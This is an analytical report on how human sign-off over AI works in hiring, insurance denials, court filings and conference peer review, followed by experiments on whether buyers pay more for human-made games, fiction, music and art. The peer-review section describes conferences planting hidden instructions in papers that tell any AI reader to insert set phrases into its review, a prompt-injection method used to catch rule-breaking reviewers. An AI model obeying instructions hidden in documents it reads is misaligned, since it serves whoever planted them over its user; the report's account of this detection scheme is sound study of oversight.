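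The objection is weaker where people know something the AI does not. Agarwal and colleagues found that giving radiologists contextual information did improve their performance. *Man and machine* describes research on 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they were better at picking out what mattered in the additional information they had. Employers could therefore reserve human review for cases where people have such information, although somebody would have to identify those cases.

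Another reply is that there are reasons besides accuracy to want human judgment. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that this kind of deference interferes with people's autonomy and with their duty to exercise judgment when the stakes are high. That could justify accepting some extra errors for the sake of human judgment, though the patient or defendant who suffers them may not agree.

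Competition makes the objection harder to answer. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people checking facts online put in less effort when the AI was confident. They also gave its predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident in their own judgment. A firm that paid for this review would get less checking when the AI was confident and some unnecessary corrections in other cases.

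### Short experiments and years of review

Experiments can make automation bias look worse than it is in the workplace. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people from an online marketplace, where workers earn more by finishing quickly and have no stake in the answer. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Experimenters also plant many errors, because otherwise there would be too few to count.

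Rare errors could make routine review worse than the experiments suggest. A reviewer who reads 300 files a week from an AI that errs once in 1,000 will meet about 15 errors a year among 15,000 files. An experiment with six cases in 75 minutes cannot reproduce the boredom of that job, or the loss of skill that may follow years of agreeing with a machine. Reviewers might instead learn where the AI tends to fail, which a short experiment would also miss.

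People checking an AI's decisions would need to notice its failures to learn from them. In a study reported by DHInsights, doctors saw an AI classify patients by how well they would respond to a treatment, and then saw the patients' outcomes. In one experiment, patients recovered equally often with and without the treatment. The doctors didn't notice that it had no effect, and did no better than laypeople had in an earlier study.

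Researchers are starting to account for time in these experiments. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design experiments in which people use an algorithm repeatedly. An employer could go further by planting a few errors in ordinary work each month and removing them before they affected anyone. After several years, the employer would know whether its reviewers were getting better at catching mistakes or had stopped looking for them.

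## How human sign-off works in hiring, insurance, courts and peer review

Experimenters know which of the AI's answers are wrong because they planted the errors. People who investigate real workplaces rarely know this, so they look for indirect signs of whether a reviewer was thinking, such as the time spent on each file or a citation to a case that does not exist.

### Hiring managers and the candidates they reject

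Most of the British employers that the UK data protection regulator, the ICO, dealt with for its 2026 report *Recruitment rewired* believed that their managers made the hiring decisions. In practice, these employers were using software to make solely automated decisions, according to the report's chapter *Meaningful human involvement*.

The tools score a candidate's written answers or skills tests for "fit", using weights the recruiter sets for qualities such as adaptability. A manager sees the scores on a dashboard and manually selects who advances. Employers argued that this manual step made the decision human, but they could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too much on the scores when there were many applications. The regulator frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low scorers' answers.

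In the ICO's case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green and also gives the manager the candidate's answers. The manager is trained to review every score, but concentrates on the green candidates, may look at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked to confirm them. For a successful candidate in the same round, a manager weighs up the score, profile and answers.

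Employers have a reason to check applicants marked green more carefully than those marked red. A weak candidate marked green can lead to a wasted interview or a bad hire, but employers won't notice the loss of a strong candidate marked red. Suppose a tool marks 50 of 500 applicants green and 450 red. A manager studies the green applicants and turns down 30 of them, then rejects all the red ones at a glance. The override rate is 6% overall, but it is 60% for green applicants and zero for red ones. The employer could truthfully say that its managers often disagree with the software, even though they rejected 450 people on its rating alone.

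The ICO relied on what employers told it and on evidence of how they used the tools, so its conclusion about low scorers is partly an inference about where managers' attention went. The chapter does not estimate how many rejected candidates deserved an interview. Some employers do not claim that humans are involved in rejections. The ICO cites a survey by the background-checking company Zinc in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel professionals reported automating rejections entirely.

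The law firm Ropes & Gray advises employers to audit how managers use these tools day to day, regardless of the documented process. In its example, a tool scores 500 CVs overnight and lists the best ten, and a manager glances at the list and invites all ten to interview. The firm thinks both UK and EU law would probably treat this as an automated decision. Even the ten invited candidates get no human judgment until the interview.

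### Cigna's 1.2-second denials

Health insurers in the United States have long employed doctors to decide whether treatment is necessary. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The report was based on corporate documents and interviews with former Cigna officials.

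The doctors used a system called PxDx, which Cigna says does not use AI to review claims. A later lawsuit alleges, according to Healthcare Dive, that PxDx looks for mismatches between a patient's diagnosis and the tests and procedures Cigna accepts for it, and that doctors then approve the resulting denials in batches. The patients' *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the doctors did this without opening patient files.

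At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports an allegation that one medical director rejected 60,000 claims in a month. That would take 20 hours at the same average speed, but 5,000 hours at five minutes per claim, and a month has fewer than 750 hours.

However the doctors divided their time, 100 hours is too little to read most of 300,000 files. They might have studied a few claims closely and approved the rest in bulk, which the average would not show. Time records can rule out careful reading when the time is very short, but a long time does not prove that anyone read carefully.

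Cigna disputes ProPublica's story. A spokesperson told Becker's that PxDx was "a simple tool to accelerate physician payments" and that the press had grossly mischaracterised it (*Cigna sued following ProPublica report on unreviewed batches of denied claims*). In its request to dismiss the case, Cigna called the article "misleading and inflammatory" (InsuranceNewsNet, *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*) and said the lawsuits misunderstood how PxDx works and when Cigna uses it.

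If a plan never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor might learn nothing relevant by opening the file. The doctor's judgment would then have gone into writing the rule, and the signature on each denial would be a formality. Axios also reports that around 80% of appealed denials were overturned, which casts doubt on this defence. However, people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and they may send records the first doctor never had. If 5% of patients appealed, an 80% success rate would mean that reviewers reversed 4% of all denials, and nobody would know how many of the other 95% were correct.

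The report prompted a committee of the US House of Representatives and state and federal regulators to investigate. Judge Dale Drozd of a federal court in California allowed part of the patients' lawsuit to go ahead on 31 March 2025 (NFP, *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed*, 2025). He let at least some of the patients pursue claims for unfair competition and for breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to manage a benefit plan in its members' interests. According to Courthouse News, he did so because Cigna's own requirements called for a human doctor to evaluate the need for care.

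Drozd ruled only on whether the claims could proceed, not on what the doctors had done. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* describes the ruling as a partial win for the insurer. But the reasoning matters for anyone who sells human judgment, because Cigna had promised a medical director's decision, and that promise gave patients something to enforce. An insurer that had promised only a correct decision would have been less exposed to this claim, at least before California and other states required a clinician's judgment by law.

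### Invented citations in court filings

Lawyers have stronger reasons than Cigna's doctors to read what they sign. Their names are on the filing, their opponents gain by finding mistakes, and the judge can punish them. Even so, lawyers keep citing cases that an AI made up.

The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI hallucinations in legal filings. It held 116 cases in May 2025 (Willison, 2025) and 712 that December (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). The total was 1,545 in June 2026, according to a short notice, *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). The software company Vaquill (2026) counted 2,184 that October, 1,492 of them in the United States.

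| Date of count | Cases | Average added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 2.7 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The total is still rising quickly, but it seems to have stopped accelerating in 2026. Penalties may have begun to work, AI systems may invent fewer cases, courts may have stopped writing about every instance, or the limit may be how many cases one person can add in a day. Nobody can calculate the failure rate without knowing how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. If the number of such filings doubled while new cases stayed at five a day, the failure rate would have halved.

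Penalties go beyond embarrassment. In November 2025, a British tribunal found one invented case and four misrepresented ones in a lawyer's filing against the Home Secretary, and Charlotin's database lists the outcome as a referral to the Bar. But the threat of punishment has not stopped lawyers from submitting AI-tainted filings. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, the legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn observes that the practice persists despite court orders on AI use, formal ethics opinions and training courses. Willison had hoped that publicity about an early case would stop lawyers from repeating the mistake, but later called this naive.

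Some courts are responding with more specific duties. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions an amendment to one American state's court rules requiring filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Checking is still necessary with specialised research tools. The library cites a 2025 study which found that tools that look up legal documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

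Invented cases are unusually easy to detect because anyone can look them up and see that they don't exist. A lawyer who signs an AI-written argument without thinking about it will not appear in the database if all its citations are real. The easiest way to avoid punishment may therefore be to check the citations but not the argument. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker, which a lawyer could use to keep fictitious cases out of court without necessarily exercising any judgment about the real ones.

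### AI-written reviews at scientific conferences

In computer science, researchers publish much of their most important work at conferences. Unpaid reviewers read and score the submitted papers, and more senior researchers called area chairs supervise the reviewers and recommend which papers to accept. Many authors have to serve as reviewers. The load is heavy, and submissions to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rose from 6,538 papers in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026.

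*Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) is the source of the most widely repeated estimate of AI-written reviews. It concerns ICLR, another large machine learning conference, which publishes its reviews. Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI text, classified 15,899 reviews for the 2026 conference as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews. Emi also ran the detector on reviews from 2022 as a control and found that it never mistook a fully human review for a fully AI-generated one.

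The control leaves out reviews that a person wrote and an AI polished, which ICLR allowed. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, had AI systems polish reviews from before 2018 and found that Pangram labelled 3.1% of them as AI-written. They conclude that the 21% figure probably includes reviews with only partial AI involvement. But a 3.1% error rate is too small to explain most of that figure. Even if people had written all 76,139 ICLR reviews and used AI only to polish them, it would produce about 2,400 false labels, far fewer than 15,899. The error rate could be higher in practice, because the detectors flagged reviews more often when the polishing AI had also seen the paper or hadn't been told to preserve the content.

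In a comparison on about 600 ICLR papers, the rival detector *Sem-Detect* (2026) classified 5% of reviews as AI-generated, while Pangram's model classified 24%. Nobody knows the true labels. The detectors differ mainly in how they distinguish heavy editing from full generation, and both find AI involvement in more than half of the reviews.

Neither detector can show whether the reviewer or an AI judged the paper. A reviewer might read for two days, reach a view and have an AI write it up, or might ask an AI for a verdict and retype it. Emi finds that reviews with more AI text give higher scores, and infers that reviewers are letting AI judge the papers as well as write the reviews. That is plausible, but lenient or hurried reviewers may simply be more likely to use AI.

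#### Bans and hidden instructions

In November 2025, ICLR warned that reviewers who posted very poor reviews with false claims or invented references would face consequences, including the rejection of their own papers. ICLR's retrospective (2026) describes a milder procedure. The organisers ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. Area chairs treated the result as one sign of low quality among others. Reviewers who repeatedly wrote poor reviews would lose their place in the reviewing pool. The retrospective does not mention any paper being rejected because its author had written a bad review.

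ICML was stricter. It assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned language models and others to one that let them use AI to understand papers and polish their text, but not to judge the work. To catch violators, the organisers hid instructions in each paper for any AI that read it to include two particular phrases in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). They drew the phrases from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to write both by chance.

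The check caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed to the ban. ICML deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of the reviewers. The organisers put the chance of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000. But the check catches only careless copying. News of the hidden text was public for almost the whole reviewing period, and a reviewer who knew about it could remove it or rewrite the AI's output.

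An anonymous survey suggests that the check missed most violators. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), 22.5% of the 732 respondents who said they had reviewed under the ban admitted using a language model. ICML had excluded the reviewers it had already caught, who made up between 4% and 5% of those under the ban. If the respondents were typical, the organisers caught about one violator in six. Many of the others may have used AI only to polish their writing or understand the paper, which broke the rule but left the judgment to the reviewer.

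The survey also gives some evidence that conscience, which the economic models of sign-off leave out, influences reviewers. More than three-quarters of respondents under the ban said they had not used AI, although they could have done so with little risk if they were careful. Among reviewers in the whole survey who had not used AI and explained why, 61.7% cited the rules and 22.2% wanted to preserve their own judgment, ownership or responsibility. One wrote that it was only fair to give other authors the kind of reading they would want for their own papers. These answers probably make reviewers look more conscientious than they are. Pangram's detector classified only 52% of the reviews of papers under the ban as human-written, and conscientious reviewers may have been more willing to answer the survey.

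NeurIPS, a third large machine learning conference, used hidden instructions in 2026 to enforce a ban on uploading papers to chatbots. *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Sören Auer noticed the hidden text while converting a paper to another format and recommended rejection, thinking that the paper's authors had planted it to manipulate AI reviewers. Auer withdrew the objection after finding similar text in a second paper. Auer also argued that treating reviewers as suspects damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Nihar Shah, who ran the scheme at ICML, reported overwhelming support for it among researchers tired of pasted AI reviews.

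#### Whether the ban changed decisions

ICML also ran an experiment on its two policies. Kim and colleagues took papers whose authors accepted either policy and randomly assigned 1,686 of them to the ban, leaving 15,191 under the permissive policy. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of those under the permissive policy. Their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32, respectively, on a scale from 1 to 6.

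The experiment does not show that human judgment made no difference. The permissive policy also forbade reviewers to hand over their judgment to AI, and many reviewers broke each policy. Among reviewers assigned at random, Pangram classified 48% of reviews under the ban as human-written and 35% under the permissive policy, so the experiment compared two groups that both used AI heavily. Similar averages could also hide different decisions, since a conference that accepts about a quarter of its papers under either policy might accept different ones.

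A larger difficulty for organisers is that AI reviews may be better than human ones, and a reviewer who believes this has less reason to feel guilty about copying an AI. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors considered unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure King and Worthington could construct. The paper also cites an earlier comparison on 119 medical articles, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT.

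Imas, quoted by Emi, says that a conference that thinks AI can replace human judgment should automate its reviews openly, and that one that wants human judgment has to punish fully AI-written reviews, or they will crowd out human ones within a few rounds. Imas adds that checking whether an AI review is good takes as much effort as reviewing the paper. The AAAI-26 conference combined the two approaches by adding a clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of 22,977 papers. About 54% of respondents to the ICML survey supported trying something similar there.

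### Human checks that changed the result

ICLR's treatment of invented references is a better example of human review. The organisers used software to extract the references from each submission and look them up in bibliographic databases and on the web. The software raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a genuine paper's title into English. Area chairs therefore checked the flagged references, and the program chairs then checked them all again by hand. At least three people looked at each paper with flagged references before ICLR rejected it, and authors could appeal.

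A person who found that a flagged reference was real could save a paper from rejection, so the checkers had a genuine part in the decision. Their task was easier than judging a whole paper or a job applicant because the question was narrow, the answer could usually be found, and the software had already reduced the work to a manageable number of cases. ICLR does not report how many flags its checkers dismissed, so their override rate is unknown. The checkers could not catch invented references that the software had missed, because they never saw them.

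People also kept control when an AI commented on work they had already done. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment at ICLR 2025 in which reviewers received automated feedback on their own reviews, and 27% of those who received it revised them. Readers who did not know which reviews had been revised found the new versions more informative. The rest kept their original reviews by doing nothing, whereas doing nothing in an ordinary approval system leaves the AI's answer in place.

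### How to interpret an override rate

As with the two loan officers who each approved 300 files, a low override rate fits both careful agreement and unread approval. The rate depends on the AI's mistakes as well as the reviewers' attention. Suppose the AI errs in a share *e* of cases, and reviewers change a share *h* of its wrong answers and a share *f* of its right ones. The override rate is then

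*o* = *eh* + (1 − *e*)*f*

The organisation observes *o* but usually knows none of the other three. Very different values of those three can produce the same rate, as in this example of 10,000 files with two possible answers each.

| What the reviewer does | AI errors before review | Answers changed | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every error and changes nothing else | 100 | 100 | 0 |
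| Catches one error in ten and changes nothing else | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Changes one answer in 100 at random | 100 | 100 | 198 |

All three reviewers have an override rate of 1%. The first removes every error, the second leaves nine in ten of them in place, and the third nearly doubles the number of errors.

To tell the three reviewers apart, the organisation could give 500 approved files to another person who sees neither the AI's answer nor the reviewer's decision. If that person judges accurately, they should find no errors among the first reviewer's files, about 45 among the second's and about 5 among the third's. The organisation could also check whether the override rate changes when the AI does. If a new version makes three times as many mistakes and the override rate stays at 1%, the reviewers are probably not responding to mistakes.

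The 80% reversal rate in Cigna's appeals also needs careful interpretation because it covers only patients who appealed. It does not measure how often doctors rejected PxDx's recommendation in the first place. ProPublica's 300,000 figure counts denials, so it leaves out any flagged claims that doctors decided to pay.

A second reader is less useful where there is no agreed right answer. King and Worthington note that human reviewers of the same paper often disagree, so a different second opinion would not show that the first reviewer had been careless. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires reviewers who use AI for any part of a review to also submit their original, self-written assessment and their exchanges with the AI. Organisers can then check whether the final judgment matches the original one without deciding which is correct. The policy forbids using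 AI to write the original assessment, but a reviewer who broke that rule would be hard to catch.

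## Experiments on what buyers pay for human-made work

A conference can reject the papers of reviewers who copy an AI, but nobody can force buyers to pay more for human work. The human premium is the extra value people place on a work because they believe a person made it. Imas's argument that rich societies will keep spending on human work depends on this premium lasting once machines can make something just as good.

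Experimenters have looked for a price premium on human-made work in computer games, fiction, music and art. People say they would pay more for human work, and they rate a work more highly when they think a person made it. When they have to pay, though, the premium is often too small to detect. Without a label, they often cannot tell which works a person made.

### What people say they would pay

In *Struggle Premium* (Sultana, Islam and colleagues, 2024), 51 of 70 participants (72.9%) said they would pay more for human-made creative work. The participants were mainly students, chosen because they regularly looked at digital creative work. The question allowed only yes or no, so it didn't measure how much more they would pay. Before answering, participants had looked at works accompanied by signs of the maker's effort, which the researchers had included to bring effort to mind.

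Chorus.fm's *Survey Says Users Want AI-Music Disclosure* quotes a Reuters report on a survey by the music service Deezer, in which 40% of respondents said they would skip AI-generated songs entirely. Listeners can only do this if they recognise the songs, and about 71% of respondents were surprised to find that they could not tell AI songs from human ones.

Many laboratory studies collect ratings instead of payments, so they don't measure what people would pay. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments in which people liked a painting less, and found it less beautiful and less valuable, when they were told that an AI had made it.

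### How to measure the premium with money

Experimenters can get honest answers by asking each buyer for the most they would pay and then drawing a price at random. If the price is below their maximum, they pay the price and get the good. Otherwise they keep their money. Suppose a game is worth 40 cents to you. If you say 60, you may have to pay 55 cents, and if you say 20, you may miss the chance to buy it for 30. You do best by saying 40. A second-price auction works similarly, because the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid.

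Honest prices still do not isolate the premium, since a human painting might sell for more than an AI one because it is a better painting. Experimenters can deal with this by putting different labels on the same work. Alternatively, they can compare human and AI works twice, once with labels and once without. If *H* and *A* are the average amounts people would pay for human and AI work, then

human premium = (*H* − *A* with labels) − (*H* − *A* without labels)

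The second method works only if buyers without labels cannot tell the two kinds of work apart.

### Computer games designed with and without people

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) set up a small market in computer games to test whether people are better than AI at designing things that other people like, and whether buyers prefer a human designer for its own sake. Their three studies had 1,025 participants and produced more than 1,600 games.

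In the first study, 296 people designed games and then bought each other's. Each design started from a plain black-and-white game similar to Tetris or Pong. The designer sent three messages to an AI coding agent, which changed the game after each one. Designers tried out the current version before writing the next message. For the AI-designed games, a language model wrote one message proposing a redesign, and the same coding agent carried it out. The model could not play the result or improve it. Buyers then named the most they would pay, up to $1, to play the new game for at least a minute instead of the plain one.

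Buyers would pay an average of $0.47 for games the AI designed alone and $0.37 for games people designed. Conlon and Schwardmann also recruited 180 game developers, graphic designers and other creative professionals. Buyers rated the professionals' games above the amateurs' but below the AI's, even for creativity. The AI's games may have been rated higher because they contained more ideas, since its single message averaged 235 words, while the professionals wrote 89 words per game across all three messages and the amateurs wrote 60.

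Knowing who had designed a game made almost no difference to what buyers would pay. Across the studies, buyers without this information would pay 6.8 cents more for AI-designed games than for human-designed ones, and buyers who had it would pay 6.0 cents more. By the formula above, the human premium was 0.8 cents, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Buyers without labels could not tell the games apart, and gave the AI's games a 59.3% chance of having a human designer and the human games a 58.2% chance. Buyers with labels remembered them correctly for 92.8% of games. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer also made no difference.

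These results do not rule out a modest premium. The p-value for the 0.8-cent difference is 0.79, which implies a margin of error of about 6 cents either way, so the premium could be nearly 7 cents, or almost a fifth of what buyers would pay for a human-designed game. But a premium of that size would only have brought the human designers level with the AI, without paying for any of their time.

The coding agent wrote all the code for the "human" games too, and the label in the first study told buyers that the designer was another participant "who worked with an AI, just like you did". Buyers who care about handmade things might therefore have seen little reason to prefer either kind of game. This makes the experiment a weak test of demand for handmade games, but a good test of demand for human direction of an AI, which is closer to what many workers now offer.

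By that standard, the designers participated genuinely, because their choices determined what each game became. But buyers rewarded them less for participating than they would have for deferring fully to the AI. In the first study, a designer could have expected to earn about 10 cents more per game by passing the AI's idea to the coding agent unchanged.

The designers did not expect this result. Before reading the AI's idea, amateurs predicted that their own games would beat the AI's by 9 cents, and professionals predicted a margin of 17 cents. Both groups reversed their predictions after reading it. Most had enjoyed designing their games and were proud of them, although watching the AI work seemed to reduce their pride slightly. They might keep making games for pleasure, as Bostrom's hobbyists would, but this market gave them no financial reason to rely on their own ideas.

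### One story with two labels

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, compared what people say about fiction with what they will give up to read it. They showed 654 Americans a short story about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. GPT-4 had written it in the style of the acclaimed author Jason Brown. They told half the readers that ChatGPT had written the story and let the other half believe that Brown had.

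The story broke off partway through. Readers stated how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes they would spend copying out text, to read the ending. Whether they got to read on depended on a random price.

Readers who had seen the AI label rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, with the largest drops in authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. But they offered only 0.2 cents (1.1%) less for the ending than other readers did, were willing to work for almost exactly as long, and had spent about as much time reading.

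After naming their prices, 36.6% of participants said they would pay more for human writing. Most of this group thought human writing was more meaningful, and nearly two-thirds cared about writers' livelihoods. The AI label lowered the group's ratings by 0.5 standard deviations but did not significantly change how much they offered to pay.

The conflict between ratings and payment may be smaller than it looks. In the same experiment, readers who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more for the ending. At that rate, a fall of 0.28 standard deviations in ratings would reduce offers by only 1.3 cents. Abel and Johnson could rule out payment differences above 0.18 standard deviations, which is between 2 and 3 cents, so they could easily have missed a premium of 1.3 cents.

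The design may also have reduced the premium, because readers halfway through a story probably wanted to know how it ended, whoever had written it. But the human label came with an admired author's name, which would tend to increase the premium.

Brown had nothing to do with the story, so the higher ratings rewarded a contribution that no person had made.

### Songs and art prints

The evidence of a premium is better for music. *When Music is Made by AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) reports three studies with German-speaking participants. The first, a survey of 2,000 people, found no clear rejection of music composed by AI. In the second, an experiment with 425 people, telling participants that an AI had made a piece of electronic dance music did not lower their ratings. The third, with 1,248 regular listeners to pop and dance music, varied both who had made the songs and whether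 listeners knew.

In *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026), Friedrichsen and colleagues summarize research in which listeners generally could not tell AI songs from human ones. Without labels, listeners slightly preferred the AI songs and were willing to pay about as much for them as for the human ones. When they learned that AI had made a song, they were less keen to hear it again and would pay less for it. Friedrichsen and colleagues attribute this drop mainly to pop listeners. Perhaps pop fans want a connection with a singer while many dance fans want something to dance to, but that is a guess.

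Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* describes research by Sarah Wu and Kevin Holmes, who found that people imagined less of a story while listening to music if they thought an AI had composed it, even when a person had. Mislabeling can therefore harm a human composer whose work is labeled as AI, or help someone who sells AI music as human-made.

Unlike a song or a minute of play, which people use up, an art print can be kept and hung where visitors will see it. In *Valuing AI Art*, Lane, Pickard and Walker (2024) planned laboratory auctions of prints with 240 people, using images that viewers in an online test could not reliably identify as human or AI. Their 2025 working paper is titled *No silver lining: Consumer indifference between human and AI production*. But the plan allowed for only 60 people in each group, which is enough to reliably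 detect a difference of about half a standard deviation but would often miss a smaller one.

The same researchers, joined by Timo Heinrich, then designed a larger experiment that added mugs printed with haiku. Their plan, *Valuing AI Art* (2026), called for 252 people in each of four groups. Each person would have £12 to bid in second-price auctions against three others, and would know whether people or an AI had created the pictures or poems on sale. The researchers planned to match each human work with an AI work for which other people would pay about the same without knowing the source, so any difference in bids should come mainly from beliefs about the maker.

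If bids varied as much as they did in the laboratory, these auctions could detect a difference of about 58p. Despite the earlier result, the researchers predicted that people would bid less for AI work. Lane, Pickard and colleagues reported indifference in 2025, but they released a further paper, *A Silver Lining?*, in July 2026.

Scarcity may matter more than ownership. In an art-print experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid on prints that were described as having more or less AI involvement and as either the only copy or one of many. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44% and that of an AI-generated print by 21%.

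Those percentages measure how much exclusivity added to the price, not how much more buyers paid for human work. Suppose prints of both kinds would sell for $10 if many copies existed. The only copy of the human print would then sell for $14.40 and the only copy of the AI print for $12.10. Buyers would pay 19% more for the human print than for the AI print, but only if each was unique. This could help explain why Lane and colleagues first found indifference, if their bidders did not think of the prints as unique.

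### A bonus for people or a penalty for AI

A human premium can arise because buyers pay more for work they know is human-made, less for work they know is AI-made, or both. According to MIT Sloan's summary of *Human Favoritism, Not AI Aversion*, Yunhao Zhang and a colleague found that people favoured content they knew a person had created but were not averse to AI content. Friedrichsen and colleagues found that listeners would pay less when told of AI's role, which looks more like a penalty for AI use.

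Part of this difference could come from what buyers assume about unlabelled work. Suppose they would pay a premium *P* for work they know is human-made, and think an unlabelled work has a probability *b* of being human-made. Their offer for it then already includes *bP*. A human label adds the remaining (1 − *b*)*P*, and an AI label removes *bP*.

In the games experiment, buyers put *b* at about 59%. With a premium of $10, a human label would add $4.10 and an AI label would subtract $5.90. If AI work became common enough to lower *b* to 20%, the human label would add $8 and the AI label would subtract only $2. The same preference would therefore look like a penalty for AI work when *b* is 59% and a bonus for human work when it is 20%. Human makers would also have more reason to prove their involvement as AI work spread, provided that buyers believed the proof.

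Comparison can also create a premium. In *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, people placed more creative value on human-labelled art when they compared it with AI-labelled art than with other human-labelled art. An experiment that shows each person only one label might miss a preference that would appear where both are sold. This does not explain the games result, because those buyers could see both labels and still showed no premium.

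### Favourites and guesses about who made them

Outside experiments, people usually see pictures and hear songs without a reliable label, and have to guess who made them. Their guesses seem to depend partly on what they like.

In late 2024, the blog Astral Codex Ten published 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and asked readers which ones a person had made. The median reader got 60% right, when guessing would give 50%. Chen and colleagues analysed the answers of 9,152 readers who had also named a favourite picture and judged whether a person or AI had made it.

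These readers thought a person had made their favourite 76.6% of the time, while other readers thought so of the same pictures 54.6% of the time. After adjusting for how human each picture looked to readers in general and how often each reader answered "human", Chen and colleagues found that readers were 22.1 percentage points more likely to think a person had made a picture if it was their favourite. The figure was 21.8 points for AI-made favourites and 22.4 for human-made ones, so readers were not simply recognising good human art. The pattern held for all 50 pictures.

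The tendency to believe that a favourite picture was human-made was strongest among people who disliked AI art. Among those with the lowest opinion of it, 47% chose an AI-made favourite, and 80% of that group believed a person had made it. Even readers who described art as their job or greatest passion, who judged 66.9% of the pictures correctly, were 22.8 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite.

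People may enjoy a picture more because they believe a person made it, or they may conclude that a person made it because they enjoy it. The blog's data cannot separate these explanations, especially because readers chose their favourite after making all their guesses.

Chen and colleagues also reanalysed a poetry experiment in which 230 people rated each poem before guessing who had written it. For each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point scale, readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to think a person had written it. Their ratings were a bad guide to authorship, because they gave the AI's poems an average of 5.30 and the human poets' only 4.18. They attributed 61% of the AI's poems to people, compared with 55% of the human poets'.

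Evidence also suggests that belief about who wrote a work affects how much people enjoy it. Other participants in the poetry experiment rated the poems 0.81 points higher when the experimenters attributed them to named poets instead of an AI program. Both explanations may be partly right.

The people who took the AI art test were readers of one blog who chose to participate, so they were not typical buyers. The organiser had also screened out AI pictures with obvious defects, and nobody paid for anything. Applying the results to markets requires assuming that people pay more for work they believe is human, and the experiments that involved money only partly support that assumption.

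### What buyers would reward without labels

If people do pay such a premium, the blog's results suggest who would receive it in a market without labels. Suppose buyers pay $20 extra for a picture they believe a person made and nothing extra otherwise. The table uses the shares of readers who believed a person had made each kind of picture.

| Picture | Readers who thought a person made it | Average extra payment |
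|---|---|---|
| Human-made, the reader's favourite | 87% | $17.40 |
| AI-made, the reader's favourite | 68% | $13.60 |
| Human-made, not the reader's favourite | 65% | $13.00 |
| AI-made, not the reader's favourite | 46% | $9.20 |

A human maker brings in $3.80 more, whether or not the picture is the reader's favourite, and being the favourite brings in $4.40 more. The $3.80 would cover less than a third of the extra $12 that human work cost to make in the earlier example of fakes driving out genuine work. A seller would gain more by making pictures people love than by employing a person, and an AI seller with a very appealing picture would earn a larger premium than a human artist with a less appealing one.

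The $3.80 also depends on readers telling human pictures from AI ones slightly better than chance. Buyers of the computer games could not tell human work from AI work at all, so a human designer would have earned no premium in that market.

Sellers of AI work could collect this premium without lying, because buyers would assume on their own that a person made the work. The premium might not collapse as it does in Akerlof's model, where buyers offer less as the share of fakes rises. Buyers who take their enjoyment of a picture as a sign that a person made it might know that the market is full of AI pictures and still believe that the one they love is human-made. They would keep paying extra for what they believe is human work, and much of that money would go to sellers of AI work.

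Disclosure rules could redirect some of this spending. But Friedrichsen and colleagues point out that, under the EU AI Act, a song with AI-written lyrics or backing may need no label if a person keeps final oversight of the whole process. If nobody checks what that oversight involves, a quick approval could be enough to avoid the label, and the song would keep whatever premium listeners pay for music they assume is human-made.

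### Why the results differ

The experiments sold different things, and "human-made" did not mean the same in all of them.

| Experiment | What buyers could get | What "human" meant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | At least a minute with a game | A person directed an AI | No detectable premium |
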